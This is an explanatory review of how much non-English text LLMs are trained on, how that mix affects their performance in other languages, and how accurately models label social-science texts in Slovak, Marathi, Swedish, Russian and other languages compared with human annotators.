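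Hayase and colleagues did this with up to 30,000 merges and 116 categories: 111 languages, four kinds of English text, and code. Their samples never matched the original text exactly, so some of the inequalities contradicted each other. They used linear programming to find the share of each category that violated the inequalities by the smallest total amount.

The method is very accurate on tokenizers whose language mix is known, with a typical error of about 0.015 percentage points for mixes of ten languages. The error rose to about 1.7 points when the samples came from Wikipedia and the tokenizer's text came from the wider web. For tokenizers that start from characters, as those of Llama, Gemma and Mistral do, the error was about 0.9 points.

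The table shows the results for released tokenizers as shares of bytes. Counting bytes gives some scripts a larger share than counting characters would, because a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and a Hindi character three, while an unaccented Latin letter takes one.

| Tokenizer | Models that used it | English | Other languages | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2, GPT-3 | 99% | 0% | 1% |
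| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 34% | 3% | 63% |
| Claude | Claude 1 and 2 | 39% | 4% | 58% |
| Llama | Llama, Llama 2 | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| Gemma | Gemma | 46% | 28% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 28% | 39% | 33% |
| Mistral Nemo | Mistral Nemo | 35% | 47% | 18% |

These shares describe the text used to train the tokenizer, and a developer can pretrain the model on a different mix. Excluding code, English made up 61% of the text for Llama 2's tokenizer but 98% of the pretraining documents with an identified language. The two percentages use different units, but that cannot explain such a large gap. For Llama 3, Meta reused GPT-3.5's merges and added 27,744 more. The text used for the added merges was about 48% non-English, whereas the pretraining mix for Llama 3.1 was 8% multilingual. In contrast, GPT-3's pretraining data was about 7% non-English, although its tokenizer was built from text that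 was 99% English.

The 39% figure for GPT-4o is therefore good evidence that OpenAI wanted the model to process many languages efficiently, but weak evidence of how much non-English text it was trained on.

### Estimating the mix from the model's own output

Takase and Honda tried to measure each language's share of the pretraining data more directly. They gave each model only the marker that opens a text and had it generate 100,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens. Without a prompt, a model should produce each language about as often as that language appeared in training. They identified the language of each sequence with fastText and used the shares as their estimate.

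| Source | English | Largest other language | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (sample) | 43.0% | Russian, 9.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 2 (disclosed by Meta) | 89.7% | German, 0.2% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3% | Chinese, 2.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.7% | Chinese, 16.2% | 6.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4% | Chinese, 22.8% | 3.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9% | Spanish, 6.2% | 18.9% |
| LLM-jp-3 | 63.4% | Japanese, 36.4% | 0.2% |
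| Sarashina2.2 | 73.7% | Japanese, 21.3% | 5.0% |

English is the most common language in the pretraining data of all the models, including the two that Japanese developers built for Japanese. Russian, the second most common language in the Common Crawl sample, makes up at most 1.3% of any model's data.

To test the method, Takase and Honda compared their estimates for Llama 2 with Meta's published figures. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of language pairs that appear in the same order in both lists minus the share that appear in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.77 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.80 for the 13-billion-parameter version, so about nine in ten pairs were in the same order. For models with public training data, it was 0.71 for OLMo and 0.61 to 0.63 for LLM-jp.

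Rank correlations depend only on the order of the values, so these results do not show whether the estimated shares are accurate. The paper's table doesn't show this either, because its Llama 2 row contains Meta's figures instead of the estimates.

For Llama 3.1, the estimate leaves 7.7% for languages other than English, close to the 8% in Meta's mix. But Meta's mix was also 17% code, and the estimate has only 1.7% outside the ten languages it lists, so FastText probably labelled most of the code as English. If it labelled all of the code that way, English text alone would be nearer 75%. The table also does not show that Llama 3.1 had more English than Llama 2, because Meta counted much of Llama 2's code as unknown.

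Estimates for rare languages are noisy because a language with 0.005% of the data, the cut-off for Meta's list, would appear in about five of the 100,000 sequences. When Takase and Honda repeated the test on the larger Llama 2 model with two new random seeds, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.71. These are noticeably lower than 0.80, though they describe the result as stable.

The estimates also come from small models (1.8 to 8 billion parameters), and larger models in the same family may have had a different mix. Gemma 3's Spanish share is almost four times its French share, although the two languages are equally common in the Common Crawl sample. That could reflect Google's choices or a quirk of the 4-billion-parameter version.

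Finally, the method needs a model that has only been pretrained. The correlation fell to about 0.6 on versions of Llama 2 with further training. Researchers cannot apply the method to closed chat models, which companies offer only after further training.

### Models in use in late 2026

No one outside the companies that make the leading closed models knows how much of their pretraining data is English. A researcher who uses one of these models to label Polish speeches cannot find out how much Polish it learned from, and a published tokenizer would give only a hint. English probably still has the largest share, as it did in every model that Takase and Honda examined.

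More is known about open models. In the 2024 and 2025 versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, English and code together probably made up between 70% and 95% of the data. Chinese was a clear second in Qwen. Takase and Honda tested no models from 2026, and the documentation for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the newest models in Islam and Zaman's audit, does not provide an estimate. Trinity Large and Apertus 1.5 show that developers now make very different choices, so a figure for one model is a poor guide to another.

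A small share can still be a large amount of text. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens and Qwen 3 on 36 trillion, according to Langlais and colleagues. If the estimate that German makes up 0.3% of Qwen 3's training data is right, that is about 108 billion tokens, over a third of GPT-3's total for all languages. This figure does not establish whether Qwen 3 has enough German text to perform well in the language.

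The outlook is worse for languages with less text. Languages outside the ten most common in Common Crawl make up 15.3% of the web sample but only an estimated 1.0% of Qwen 3's pretraining data. That 1% includes Korean, Hindi, Vietnamese, Swahili and all the others, and the sampling method is too coarse to estimate each language's share.

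## How the training mix affects performance in other languages

A model trained on little Bengali text could mislabel a Bengali post in several ways. Suppose the task is to label whether a post is hostile, and the post mocks a politician by comparing her to a foolish character in a well-known Bengali film. The tokenizer may split the words into many short pieces. A key slang word may have appeared too rarely in training for the model to learn its meaning. The model may represent the sentence in a form close to English and lose a nuance of tone that English lacks. Even if it interprets every word correctly, it may miss the insult because it has not learned that the character is a fool.

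Most of the evidence on these problems comes from school and exam questions, not from annotation. It is fairly good evidence that models understand some languages less well and know less about their speakers' cultures. There is also direct evidence that some models use English internally, but it does not show that this causes errors. The evidence on token splitting is the weakest.

### Split words and weak vocabulary

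Splitting affects some languages much more than others. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* lists web text in 13 languages, measured with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer. The Hindi text averages about 1,140 tokens per document, and the Bengali text about 2,550, though some of that difference may come from longer Bengali documents.

A one-letter piece carries almost no meaning, so the model has to work out the word from the combination of pieces. When each word takes more tokens, a fixed number of training tokens also covers less text. Both effects could plausibly lower accuracy, but the Bengali figures don't measure accuracy. Researchers would have to train models on the same text with different tokenizers to isolate the effect of tokenization.

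Reading tests are better evidence that models understand some languages less well. Belebele asks the same multiple-choice questions about the same short passages in every language, and the answers depend little on outside facts. *MEXA* reports that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 (2024) answered 88% of the English questions correctly but averaged 57% in the other languages. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 95% and 77%. A wrong answer usually means the model misunderstood the passage or the question, although weaker reasoning in that language would produce the same errors.

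Translation quality is another measure of a model's ability in a language. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) compared it with scores on nine other benchmarks for 14 models of up to 72 billion parameters. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the median correlation was between 0.87 and 0.91 across three measures of translation quality. This is consistent with weak vocabulary lowering performance on other tasks, but a shortage of training text could also lower translation and benchmark scores independently.

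### English as an internal pivot

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and researchers can check which word it would produce if it stopped at a given layer. According to *MEXA*, Wendler and colleagues did this with Llama 2 in 2024. When the correct next word was in another language, the middle layers gave its English equivalent a higher probability, and the correct word became the more probable of the two only in the upper layers. For example, if the correct word were the German "Blume", the middle layers would give "flower" a higher probability.

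In 2024, Zhong and colleagues found that a model trained mainly on English and Japanese used both languages internally, so the languages a model uses internally seem to depend on its training mix. Zhao and colleagues proposed the same year that models reason in English in the middle layers but still draw on knowledge from several languages.

*MEXA* bases a score on the idea of a pivot. It compares the numbers that represent about 100 sentences in a language inside the model with those that represent their English translations. A pair counts as aligned if the two sentences are closer to each other than either is to any mismatched sentence. The share of aligned pairs had an average correlation of 0.90 with the models' task scores across languages. However, the amount of training text in a language could be raising both its alignment and its scores. The nine models also all date from 2024 or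 earlier.

Relying on English can help a model. If it connects a math question in Swahili to what it learned in English, it may find the answer despite having seen little mathematics in Swahili. Takase and Honda cite earlier work in which models did better on such problems when prompted to think in English.

For annotation, the danger is that a representation close to English might lose distinctions that English doesn't make. German, for example, has a formal and an informal word for "you", and addressing a minister with the informal one can be an insult. A high alignment score would not prove that this distinction had been lost, because a German sentence only has to be closer to its own translation than to unrelated sentences. Its representation could still include details specific to German.

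### Mathematics in translation

Takase and Honda tested four open models on MGSM, the school mathematics problems translated from English, with six worked examples in each prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in seven of the 11 languages.

| Model | English | German | French | Japanese | Chinese | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.2 | 71.2 | 64.4 | 76.0 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
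| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 88.0 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 89.6 | 83.2 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.8 | 67.2 | 64.0 | 53.2 | 60.0 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 | 86.8 | 80.4 | 75.6 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 84.4 |

Every model did best in English, but scores in the other languages don't rise with the amount of text available. Three of the four models did worse in French than in Bengali, although the web has far more French. Since models from two developers share this pattern, the cause may be faulty French questions or the way the test marks answers.

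The Swahili questions could have faults too, but these cannot explain all of Qwen3's 21-point gap. Gemma 3 answered 84.4% of the questions correctly, so at least that many must be answerable. The English share of the training data doesn't explain the difference between the two models either, because Takase and Honda estimate it at about three quarters for both. Gemma 3's data seems to have been spread over more languages, which could explain the Swahili result, but the models differ in many other ways.

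### Knowledge of a culture

A model can do well on exam questions in Japanese but poorly on questions about Japan. Takase and Honda compared scores on a translated exam with scores on NIILC and JAQKET, two question sets that require knowledge of Japanese culture.

| Model | Translated exam, in Japanese | NIILC | JAQKET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.7 | 30.7 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B (further training on Japanese) | 36.2 | 58.3 | 65.5 |
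| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.2 | 26.8 | 49.9 |
| Sarashina2.2 3B (built for Japanese) | 30.2 | 52.0 | 68.2 |

Sarashina has less than a tenth of Qwen's parameters and scored half as high on the exam, yet it did far better on both cultural tests. On a third cultural test, a subset of the Japanese exam set JMMLU, Qwen scored slightly higher, 84.3 to 81.9. JMMLU is multiple choice, and recognising the right answer in a list is easier than recalling it. An annotator also chooses from a list, but the labels "hostile" and "not hostile" contain no information about the film character.

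Across a larger set of models, each tenfold increase in the compute spent on Japanese text added roughly the same number of points to cultural scores. Scores on the translated tests rose in the same way with total compute, whatever the language of the training text. This suggests that developers can keep improving Japanese mathematics scores with mostly English data, while knowledge of Japan requires training on Japanese.

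Neither trend is tight, since compute accounts for 57% of the variation in cultural scores and 60% in scores on the translated tests. Takase and Honda calculate compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, so a larger model is assigned more Japanese compute even if it was trained on the same text. They also estimated the Japanese share themselves. They tested only one language and no model larger than 32 billion parameters.

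Further training on a language can make a model worse at some tasks in that language. ABEJA's Japanese version of Qwen2.5-32B gained 21 points on JAQKET, but its score on Japanese mathematics fell from 76.0 to 32.8. Its English mathematics score rose slightly, so it probably could still do the arithmetic but had trouble with the form of the Japanese answers. Researchers who choose a locally adapted model for its cultural knowledge should therefore check that it still follows instructions in the local language.

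### Share, amount and quality

If a developer doubles only the English text in a training mix, Swahili's share falls, but the model still trains on the same amount of Swahili. Comparisons between finished models rarely separate the effects of share and amount. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* by training small models from scratch on about 30 languages.

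One set of runs used a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, so more English meant less text in other languages. Loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, stayed fairly stable in the other languages until English reached about 40% of the mix, and then rose. A second set used a fixed 90 billion non-English tokens and added English on top. Loss in the other languages hardly changed, even when English made up 60% of the mix. The harm in the first set therefore came from having less non-English text, not from the extra English.

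More English did not lower the benchmark scores in other languages in either set. However, models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters do poorly on many benchmarks, so those tests may not be sensitive enough to detect a change. The loss figures are averages, so they could also hide worse performance in a single rare language.

Foroutan and colleagues also tested whether a related language helps more than English by training models on Slavic languages with English, Russian or both as the main language. English and Russian worked about equally well as long as they made up no more than half the data. Above that, when little text remained for the other languages, Russian worked slightly better. Using both gave the best results.

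The effect of text quality is harder to measure. When Foroutan and colleagues raised the number of languages from 25 to 400 and gave rare languages more than their natural share of the data, loss on the more common languages rose by up to 0.1. They blame noisy text in the rare languages, but part of the rise came from giving the common languages less data, since the rise was smaller when they held that data constant.

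*Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* tests the effect of text quality more directly. The DatologyAI team trained models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one other language. Selecting better English text raised scores in the other language by an average of 3.9%, with gains in 12 of 13 languages (all but Bengali). Selecting better text in both languages raised those scores by 16.9%. These are relative gains, so 16.9% would lift a score of 40 to about 47.

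Better English text helped most in languages similar to English. Spanish, French and German gained 8.6% on average, while Hindi and Arabic gained 3.9%. But 3.9% is also the average for all 13 languages, so similarity to English cannot fully explain the differences. The team's measures of similarity account for 38% to 49% of the variation.

The team then trained models on a trillion tokens, of which 7.75% were in the 13 other languages, or about 6 billion tokens each. On translated exams and reading tests, these models matched or beat open models trained with four to ten times as much compute. DatologyAI sells this kind of data selection, but the result agrees with Foroutan and colleagues' finding that a small share of the training data need not be a problem if the amount of text in a language is large enough.

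The same approach may not work for languages with little text. Even Hindi, the smallest of the 13 by this count, had 25 billion tokens to select from. A language with 100 million tokens on the web cannot supply 6 billion. Translating English text can fill part of the gap. In Hindi, Bengali and Arabic, adding translations of random English documents barely helped, while translations of high-quality ones raised scores by 5.1%. Translated documents add vocabulary and grammar, but presumably little information about local subjects such as Bengali films.

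Careful selection of training data may also favour the wrong text for annotation. A filter that keeps clear, informative writing should help a model answer exam questions, but it could discard the slang and insults the model needs to know to label social media posts.

### The gap to English in 2026

In the languages with published results, the strongest models now score almost as well on translated exams as on the English originals. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Multilingual support* gives results on Global MMLU, the exam questions translated from English. The table shows six of the languages, with each model's English score set to 100.

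| Model | Spanish | German | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

Older models were much further behind. OpenAI reported in its 2024 documentation for GPT-4o that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind Gilardi and colleagues' English results, scored 80.3 in English, 27.3 in Yoruba and 6.1 in Amharic. OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests, so their figures can't be combined into a trend, but the improvement is too large to be explained entirely by the choice of test.

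Reporting results as percentages of the English score makes the remaining gap look small. If Haiku 5.5 answered 90% of the English questions correctly, 87.0% of that would be 78.3%, and its error rate would more than double, from 10% to about 22%. If Fable 5.2 scored 95% in English, its error rate in Yoruba would rise only from 5% to 6.4%. A researcher who wanted to label 50,000 posts cheaply might choose Haiku, the smallest of the four models. Anthropic also ran every model at its highest reasoning setting, which few people would pay for on a job that size.

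Anthropic's documentation gives results for 14 languages besides English, out of the 42 in the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives only the average over all 42, which was 94.0%. The average would be the same if 40 languages scored 95% and the other two scored 74%. Neither document gives a separate score for Igbo or Chichewa, which are both in the test. The system card also notes that the model's output quality varies by language.

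Translated exams can also miss local knowledge. *LAG-MMLU* (2025), which tested models in Latvian and Giriama, a Kenyan language, warns that translation adds noise and carries over questions about American laws and customs. INCLUDE avoids these problems by using questions from regional exams in 44 languages. In June 2026, Anthropic reported an average of 90.5% on INCLUDE for Claude Mythos 5, compared with 93.2% on Global MMLU. The 2.7-point difference cannot be attributed to culture because the questions and languages differ, but a score above 90% shows that the model knows a good deal that English exams don't cover.

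### Solving tasks and annotating text

Exam questions are written in careful prose, and each has one correct answer. Social media posts contain slang, misspellings, dialect and sometimes two languages in one sentence. A model can misunderstand several words in a mathematics problem and still work out the answer from the numbers, but misreading one word in a sarcastic post can reverse the label.

Labels also depend on how people distinguish categories such as teasing and hostility. A model may understand every word of a Yoruba post and still label it hostile when Yoruba speakers would take it as teasing. Correcting this error requires either enough text by people who tease each other in Yoruba or a codebook that explains the difference, rather than more knowledge of grammar or facts.

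Some annotation tasks, such as sorting news articles into sport and politics, are easier than an exam. A model needs to recognise only a few words in each article, so it could do well in a language in which it fails at mathematics. A poor benchmark score does not prove that a model will label badly, but a poor score on a reading test is a serious warning for any task that depends on tone. Fable 5.2's 98.5% in Yoruba makes it reasonable to try the model on Yoruba posts, but it is not an estimate of how many labels would be right.

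## How well models label texts in other languages

Studies that compare model labels with human labels outside English have reached conflicting conclusions. GPT-4 matched trained coders on Swedish policy documents but did poorly at identifying the stance of Slovak news articles, and GPT-4o often confused different kinds of abuse in Marathi tweets. The studies used different tasks, languages and standards of success, which explains much of the conflict. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest. The weaknesses in the comparisons still matter because they would also affect tests of newer models.

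### Politicians' messages from 11 countries

Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, asked GPT-4 to identify a politician's party from a single Twitter message. In each of 11 countries, the choice was between the two largest parties. Most samples had 500 messages, half from each party, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each politician's party is a matter of record, so the gold labels contain no annotator errors.

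GPT-4 correctly identified the author's party for 93.4% of the American messages. Three researchers with doctorates in political science or related fields averaged 83.0% individually and reached 86.0% by majority vote. Crowd workers averaged 80.4% individually and reached 85.4% when ten of them voted on each message. GPT-4 sometimes picked up political signals that people missed. When one politician praised Down Syndrome Awareness Month, two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed that the author was a Democrat. GPT-4 correctly guessed Republican and, when asked why, connected the message with opposition to abortion.

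People labelled only the American messages in Törnberg's study, although the abstract claims that GPT-4 beat human coders "across all languages and country contexts". For the other countries, Törnberg compared GPT-4 with two trained classifiers. GPT-4 had the highest accuracy in every country, though not always by a statistically significant margin. One of the classifiers was a version of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, pretrained on English, so beating it on Turkish or Polish messages is weak evidence that GPT-4 labels those languages well.

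The 11 countries also include the United Kingdom and New Zealand, so they represent fewer than 11 languages. GPT-4 was more accurate in Turkey and Poland than in the United Kingdom, and least accurate in Sweden, where politicians on Twitter rarely discuss politics. The content of the messages seems to have affected accuracy more than their language did.

### Fatherhood in Swedish policy documents

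Lupo, Magnusson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Level Text Coding with LLMs*, chose a task closer to ordinary social science coding. Three of them labelled 350 sentences from Swedish parliamentary documents. They gave each sentence one of six labels for the father's role, such as passive, caring or harmful, and recorded whether it described the role explicitly and whether it stated a fact or an ideal.

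The researchers scored each coder against the other two, and the average F1 was between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on the task. GPT-4 did about as well on all three tasks when its prompt contained the full codebook and 15 labelled examples. Three open models, Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-SW3 (which is tuned for Nordic languages), did worse on the six-label task. Llama 2 and Mixtral came close on the two simpler tasks.

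Lupo and colleagues suggest that a model can agree with people as well as they agree with each other because all the coders had accepted the labels on the 15 examples. A model that learns from shared judgments tends to give labels that fall between the coders' own, since each coder keeps some personal habits. The researchers also chose the prompt by its scores on the same 350 sentences, so the result may slightly overstate the agreement.

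### Marathi tweets and news

Jadhav, Shanbhag and colleagues (2024), in *On Limitations of LLM as Annotator for Low Resource Languages*, tested six models on Marathi, a major language of western India. They used 480 or 490 texts for each task, with gold labels from published datasets. The table gives the accuracy of the two best models when prompted with labelled examples, and of BERT models fine-tuned on each task.

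| Task | Number of labels | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 3 | 82% | 81% | 80% |
| Hate speech or not | 2 | 82% | 82% | 91% |
| Type of abuse | 4 | 60% | 52% | 73% |
| Topic of news headlines | 12 | 78% | 74% | 85% |
| Topic of news paragraphs | 12 | 75% | 76% | 89% |
| Topic of full news articles | 12 | 81% | 78% | 96% |

Jadhav and colleagues conclude that language models do well in English but fall short in Marathi. But they did not test the models in English, so their results cannot show how much of the shortfall comes from the language. GPT-4o scored 82% on sentiment, which suggests that it could read most of the tweets. It did worst at separating hateful, offensive and profane tweets, categories that overlap in any language.

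The BERT models also had the advantage of training on 12,000 to 43,000 labelled texts from the same datasets, so they could learn the annotators' habits, including their mistakes. Törnberg makes this objection to any test that scores a trained classifier against labels from the same annotators who labelled its training data.

### Slovak articles and Russian posts

*ChatGPT as Your n-th Annotator*, by Hamerlik, Šuppa and colleagues, tested the January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Slovak news articles about migration. At least three annotators from a pool of 100 labelled each article, and the researchers kept only the articles with a majority label. For the GPT-4 results in the table, the researchers gave the model three similar articles with their labels before it answered. SlovakBERT is a version of BERT for Slovak. The last three columns give accuracy.

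| Question | Human agreement (alpha) | Always the most common label | SlovakBERT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the article concern Slovakia? | 0.74 | 62% | 94% | 97% |
| Is the migration into or out of Slovakia? | 0.36 | 74% | 83% | 93% |
| How relevant is it to migration? | 0.33 | 75% | 79% | 84% |
| Stance towards migration policies | 0.20 | 31% | 54% | 65% |
| Stance towards migrants | 0.18 | 37% | 54% | 70% |
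| Stance towards those who help migrants | 0.12 | 47% | 52% | 48% |

GPT-4 was excellent at deciding whether an article concerned Slovakia. When labelling an article's stance towards people who help migrants, it did no better than always choosing the most common label. It tended to answer that the article did not mention these people when annotators had seen a positive or negative stance. This may be partly because the models received only the first 2,500 characters, which shortened about a third of the articles, while the annotators could read the full text.

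Hamerlik and colleagues conclude that the models cannot yet replace annotators on complex political topics. But one team member read the models' explanations and found most of them logical, and the team used the disagreements to improve its annotation manual.

In *Comparing LLM Text Annotation Skills*, Nemkova, Ubani and Albert (2025) tested how well five models could identify which of 1,000 Telegram posts, mostly about the war in Ukraine, referred to a human rights violation. Two native speakers of Russian or Ukrainian agreed on 816 posts (kappa 0.63), and an expert in the subject settled the rest. GPT-4 had the best F1, 0.84, and an accuracy of 82%.

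That accuracy measures how often GPT-4 matched the gold labels, so it isn't comparable to the 81.6% of posts on which the two annotators agreed with each other. The figures are close, which can make GPT-4 look as good as a person. On each of the 184 disputed posts, one annotator must have matched the final label. If the third person left the other 816 labels unchanged, the two annotators matched the gold labels 91% of the time on average ((816 + 92) / 1,000), nine points more than GPT-4. This comparison favours the annotators, because they helped set the gold labels.

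The smaller models did far worse. Llama 3.2 1B usually scored an F1 of 0.68, the same as a program that flags every post would score, since 517 of the 1,000 posts referred to violations. The study provides almost no evidence about Ukrainian, because only 34 posts were in that language and they were not scored separately from the Russian ones.

### Why the conclusions differ

The studies' standards of success varied as much as the models' performance. In the Swedish study, GPT-3 gave the same label as the human coders about 62% of the time on the six-label task. The study counted this as human-level performance because the coders agreed with each other no more often. The Marathi study counted it as a failure when GPT-4o matched 60% of the gold labels on a four-label task. Jadhav and colleagues did not ask a second group of Marathi speakers to label the tweets, so it is unclear whether people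 would have done better.

Accuracy also varies widely within a language. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 48% to 97% on Slovak articles, and GPT-4o's ranged from 60% to 82% on Marathi texts. The claim that a model "can annotate Slovak" is therefore too broad to be useful.

The amount of training text in each language probably matters too, but the evidence is less clear. *Learning the Topic, Not the Language* (Nasuto, Iacus and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Meta's figures for Llama 2's training data, in which Swedish had a slightly larger share than Russian, while Slovak, Marathi and Turkish had too little text to be listed. If GPT-4's data had a similar order, this would fit the good Swedish result and the weaker Slovak and Marathi ones, but it would not explain why GPT-4 did better on Turkish politicians than on British ones.

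The models may also have seen some of the test texts in training, but memorised labels cannot explain the split between good and bad results. The risk is greatest for the politicians' messages, which were public and often appeared online next to the author's name, so Törnberg ran a further check on randomly selected users, whose party is not public. GPT-4 may have been trained on the sentences in the Swedish documents, but it could not have memorised their labels, because the researchers invented the categories for their own project. The Marathi datasets were already public, labels included, and the models still did poorly on several of them.

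A 2026 model would probably do better on most of these tasks. The strongest models now score almost as well on exam questions in Hindi and Bengali as in English, so GPT-4o's trouble with Marathi news topics is weak evidence of how well they would do. It is harder to predict how much they would improve at labeling stance in Slovak, where the human annotators seldom agreed with each other.

### Instructions in English or in the language of the text

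A researcher who wants labels for Slovak articles can write the codebook in English or in Slovak. The table compares the two options in the Slovak and Russian studies, with F1 multiplied by 100. The Slovak figures are averages over the six questions.

| Model | Texts | Type of prompt | English instructions | Local instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Slovak | Label only | 75.2 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4 | Slovak | Label and explanation | 75.6 | 77.0 |
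| GPT-3.5 | Slovak | Label only | 71.4 | 70.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Slovak | Label and explanation | 71.4 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4 | Russian | No examples | 84 | 83 |
| GPT-4 | Russian | With examples | 82 | 82 |
| GPT-3.5 | Russian | No examples | 77 | 76 |
| GPT-3.5 | Russian | With examples | 74 | 76 |
| Claude 2 | Russian | No examples | 61 | 44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Russian | No examples | 68 | 26 |
| Mistral 7B | Russian | No examples | 13 | 64 |

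The language of the instructions changed GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores by two points at most, and not always in the same direction. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error for an accuracy of 82% on 1,000 posts is more than two points either way.

Nemkova and colleagues' results contradict their claim that Russian prompts consistently improved performance. In their ten comparisons, two for each model, Russian instructions gave a higher F1 in two, English instructions did in four, and the other four were ties. In the Swedish study, Lupo and colleagues chose English instructions because Swedish ones had done worse in preliminary tests, though they give no figures.

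Smaller and older models are less predictable. Without examples, Mistral 7B found only 8% of the violations when its instructions were in English and 83% when they were in Russian. Llama 3.2 1B showed the opposite pattern, finding 97% with English instructions and 17% with Russian ones. Anyone using a small model should test instructions in both languages on a validation sample, which would reveal failures this large.

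With a strong model, a few hundred labelled texts cannot reliably detect a difference of one or two points between prompt languages. It makes more sense to use the language in which the codebook is clearest, usually the one the human annotators worked from. Translating a codebook can change its definitions, and the model and the annotators would then be applying slightly different definitions.

### Translating the texts first

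The other way to use English is to translate the texts. Nasuto and colleagues tested this on tweets containing immigration-related words, which annotators had labelled as unrelated to immigration, neutral, in favour or against. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on English tweets, then had it label 1,100 tweets machine-translated into English from other languages.

Translation made the labels less accurate. In a regression estimating how each factor changed the odds of a correct label, even a translation that human raters judged good multiplied the odds by about 0.68. If a model had a 70% chance of labelling the original tweet correctly, its chance with the translation would be about 61%. In a second regression, which allowed each model to be better at some languages than others, the chance would fall from 70% to only about 66%.

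Bad translations had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because there were few of them. If mistranslation were the cause, they should have done the most damage. Nasuto and colleagues suggest that even good translations lose cues of meaning and style, and sarcasm is a likely example.

The translator was also a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters, compressed to run cheaply. The team chose it because they planned to label 10 billion tweets, and translating them with GPT-4o would have cost about $4.5 million. At the same rate, 50,000 tweets would cost about $23. Most studies could therefore afford a much better translator, which might do less harm.

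Even so, there is little reason to translate texts for a model that already reads the language well. Translation is more useful for helping a researcher who doesn't know the language review the labels. Relying on it as the only check would be risky, because if the translation lost a text's sarcasm, the researcher and the model would misread the text in the same way.

### Fine-tuning on labelled examples

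Fine-tuning trains a model further on labelled examples of the task. Nasuto and colleagues fine-tuned one model on 1,125 English tweets, a second on those plus 750 Spanish tweets, and a third on both sets plus 75 tweets in each of ten other languages. A fourth, trained only on Spanish tweets, did worst overall. The table gives the models' F1 scores on tweets not used in training, for languages with more than 25 such tweets.

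| Language | Test tweets | English | English and Spanish | Twelve languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 425 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| English | 375 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Spanish | 250 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Arabic | 225 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Italian | 125 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Portuguese | 125 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| French | 125 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Korean | 70 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

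The last two columns give the fairest comparison, because both models were trained on the same English and Spanish tweets. Adding the other ten languages raised F1 by 16 points in Turkish, 7 in Portuguese and 6 in Italian. It made almost no difference in Arabic and lowered the score in English. A few dozen examples can evidently help a small model in some languages.

The scores in the table don't reliably show which languages are hard to label. A model trained only on English tweets scored 0.69 in English and 0.92 in Korean, a language that none of the models were trained on. The Korean sample had an unusually large share of tweets unrelated to immigration, which are the easiest to label, so the higher score surely doesn't mean the model was better at Korean than at English.

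Nasuto and colleagues conclude from their regressions that a model can learn to recognise a topic from one or two languages and apply it to others, but needs examples from many languages to identify stance. This is plausible because people use fairly predictable words to talk about migrants in most languages, while the ways they express praise and contempt vary more from place to place. It also fits their results, in which the English and Spanish model was best at recognising unrelated tweets and the multilingual model was best at recognising support for immigration.

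However, the regressions include tweets from the training data. Of the 100 Hungarian tweets, for example, the multilingual model had trained on 75 and the others on none. The analysis adjusts for training tweets with one average effect across all four models, which is not enough to remove the multilingual model's advantage. On the 25 Hungarian tweets that were new to every model, the multilingual model scored 0.70 and the English model 0.65, a gap that one or two labels could account for.

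The Marathi and Slovak studies give a rough idea of how much labelled data fine-tuning needs. In the Slovak study, SlovakBERT had 2,300 to 3,700 training articles for each question, and GPT-4 beat it on five of the six questions. In Marathi, GPT-4o and BERT were about even on sentiment, for which BERT had 12,000 training tweets. BERT clearly won on the other tasks, each of which had more than 20,000 training texts. The tasks differ too much to establish a threshold, but a project that can collect only a few hundred labels would probably do better to prompt a strong model and use the labels to check it.

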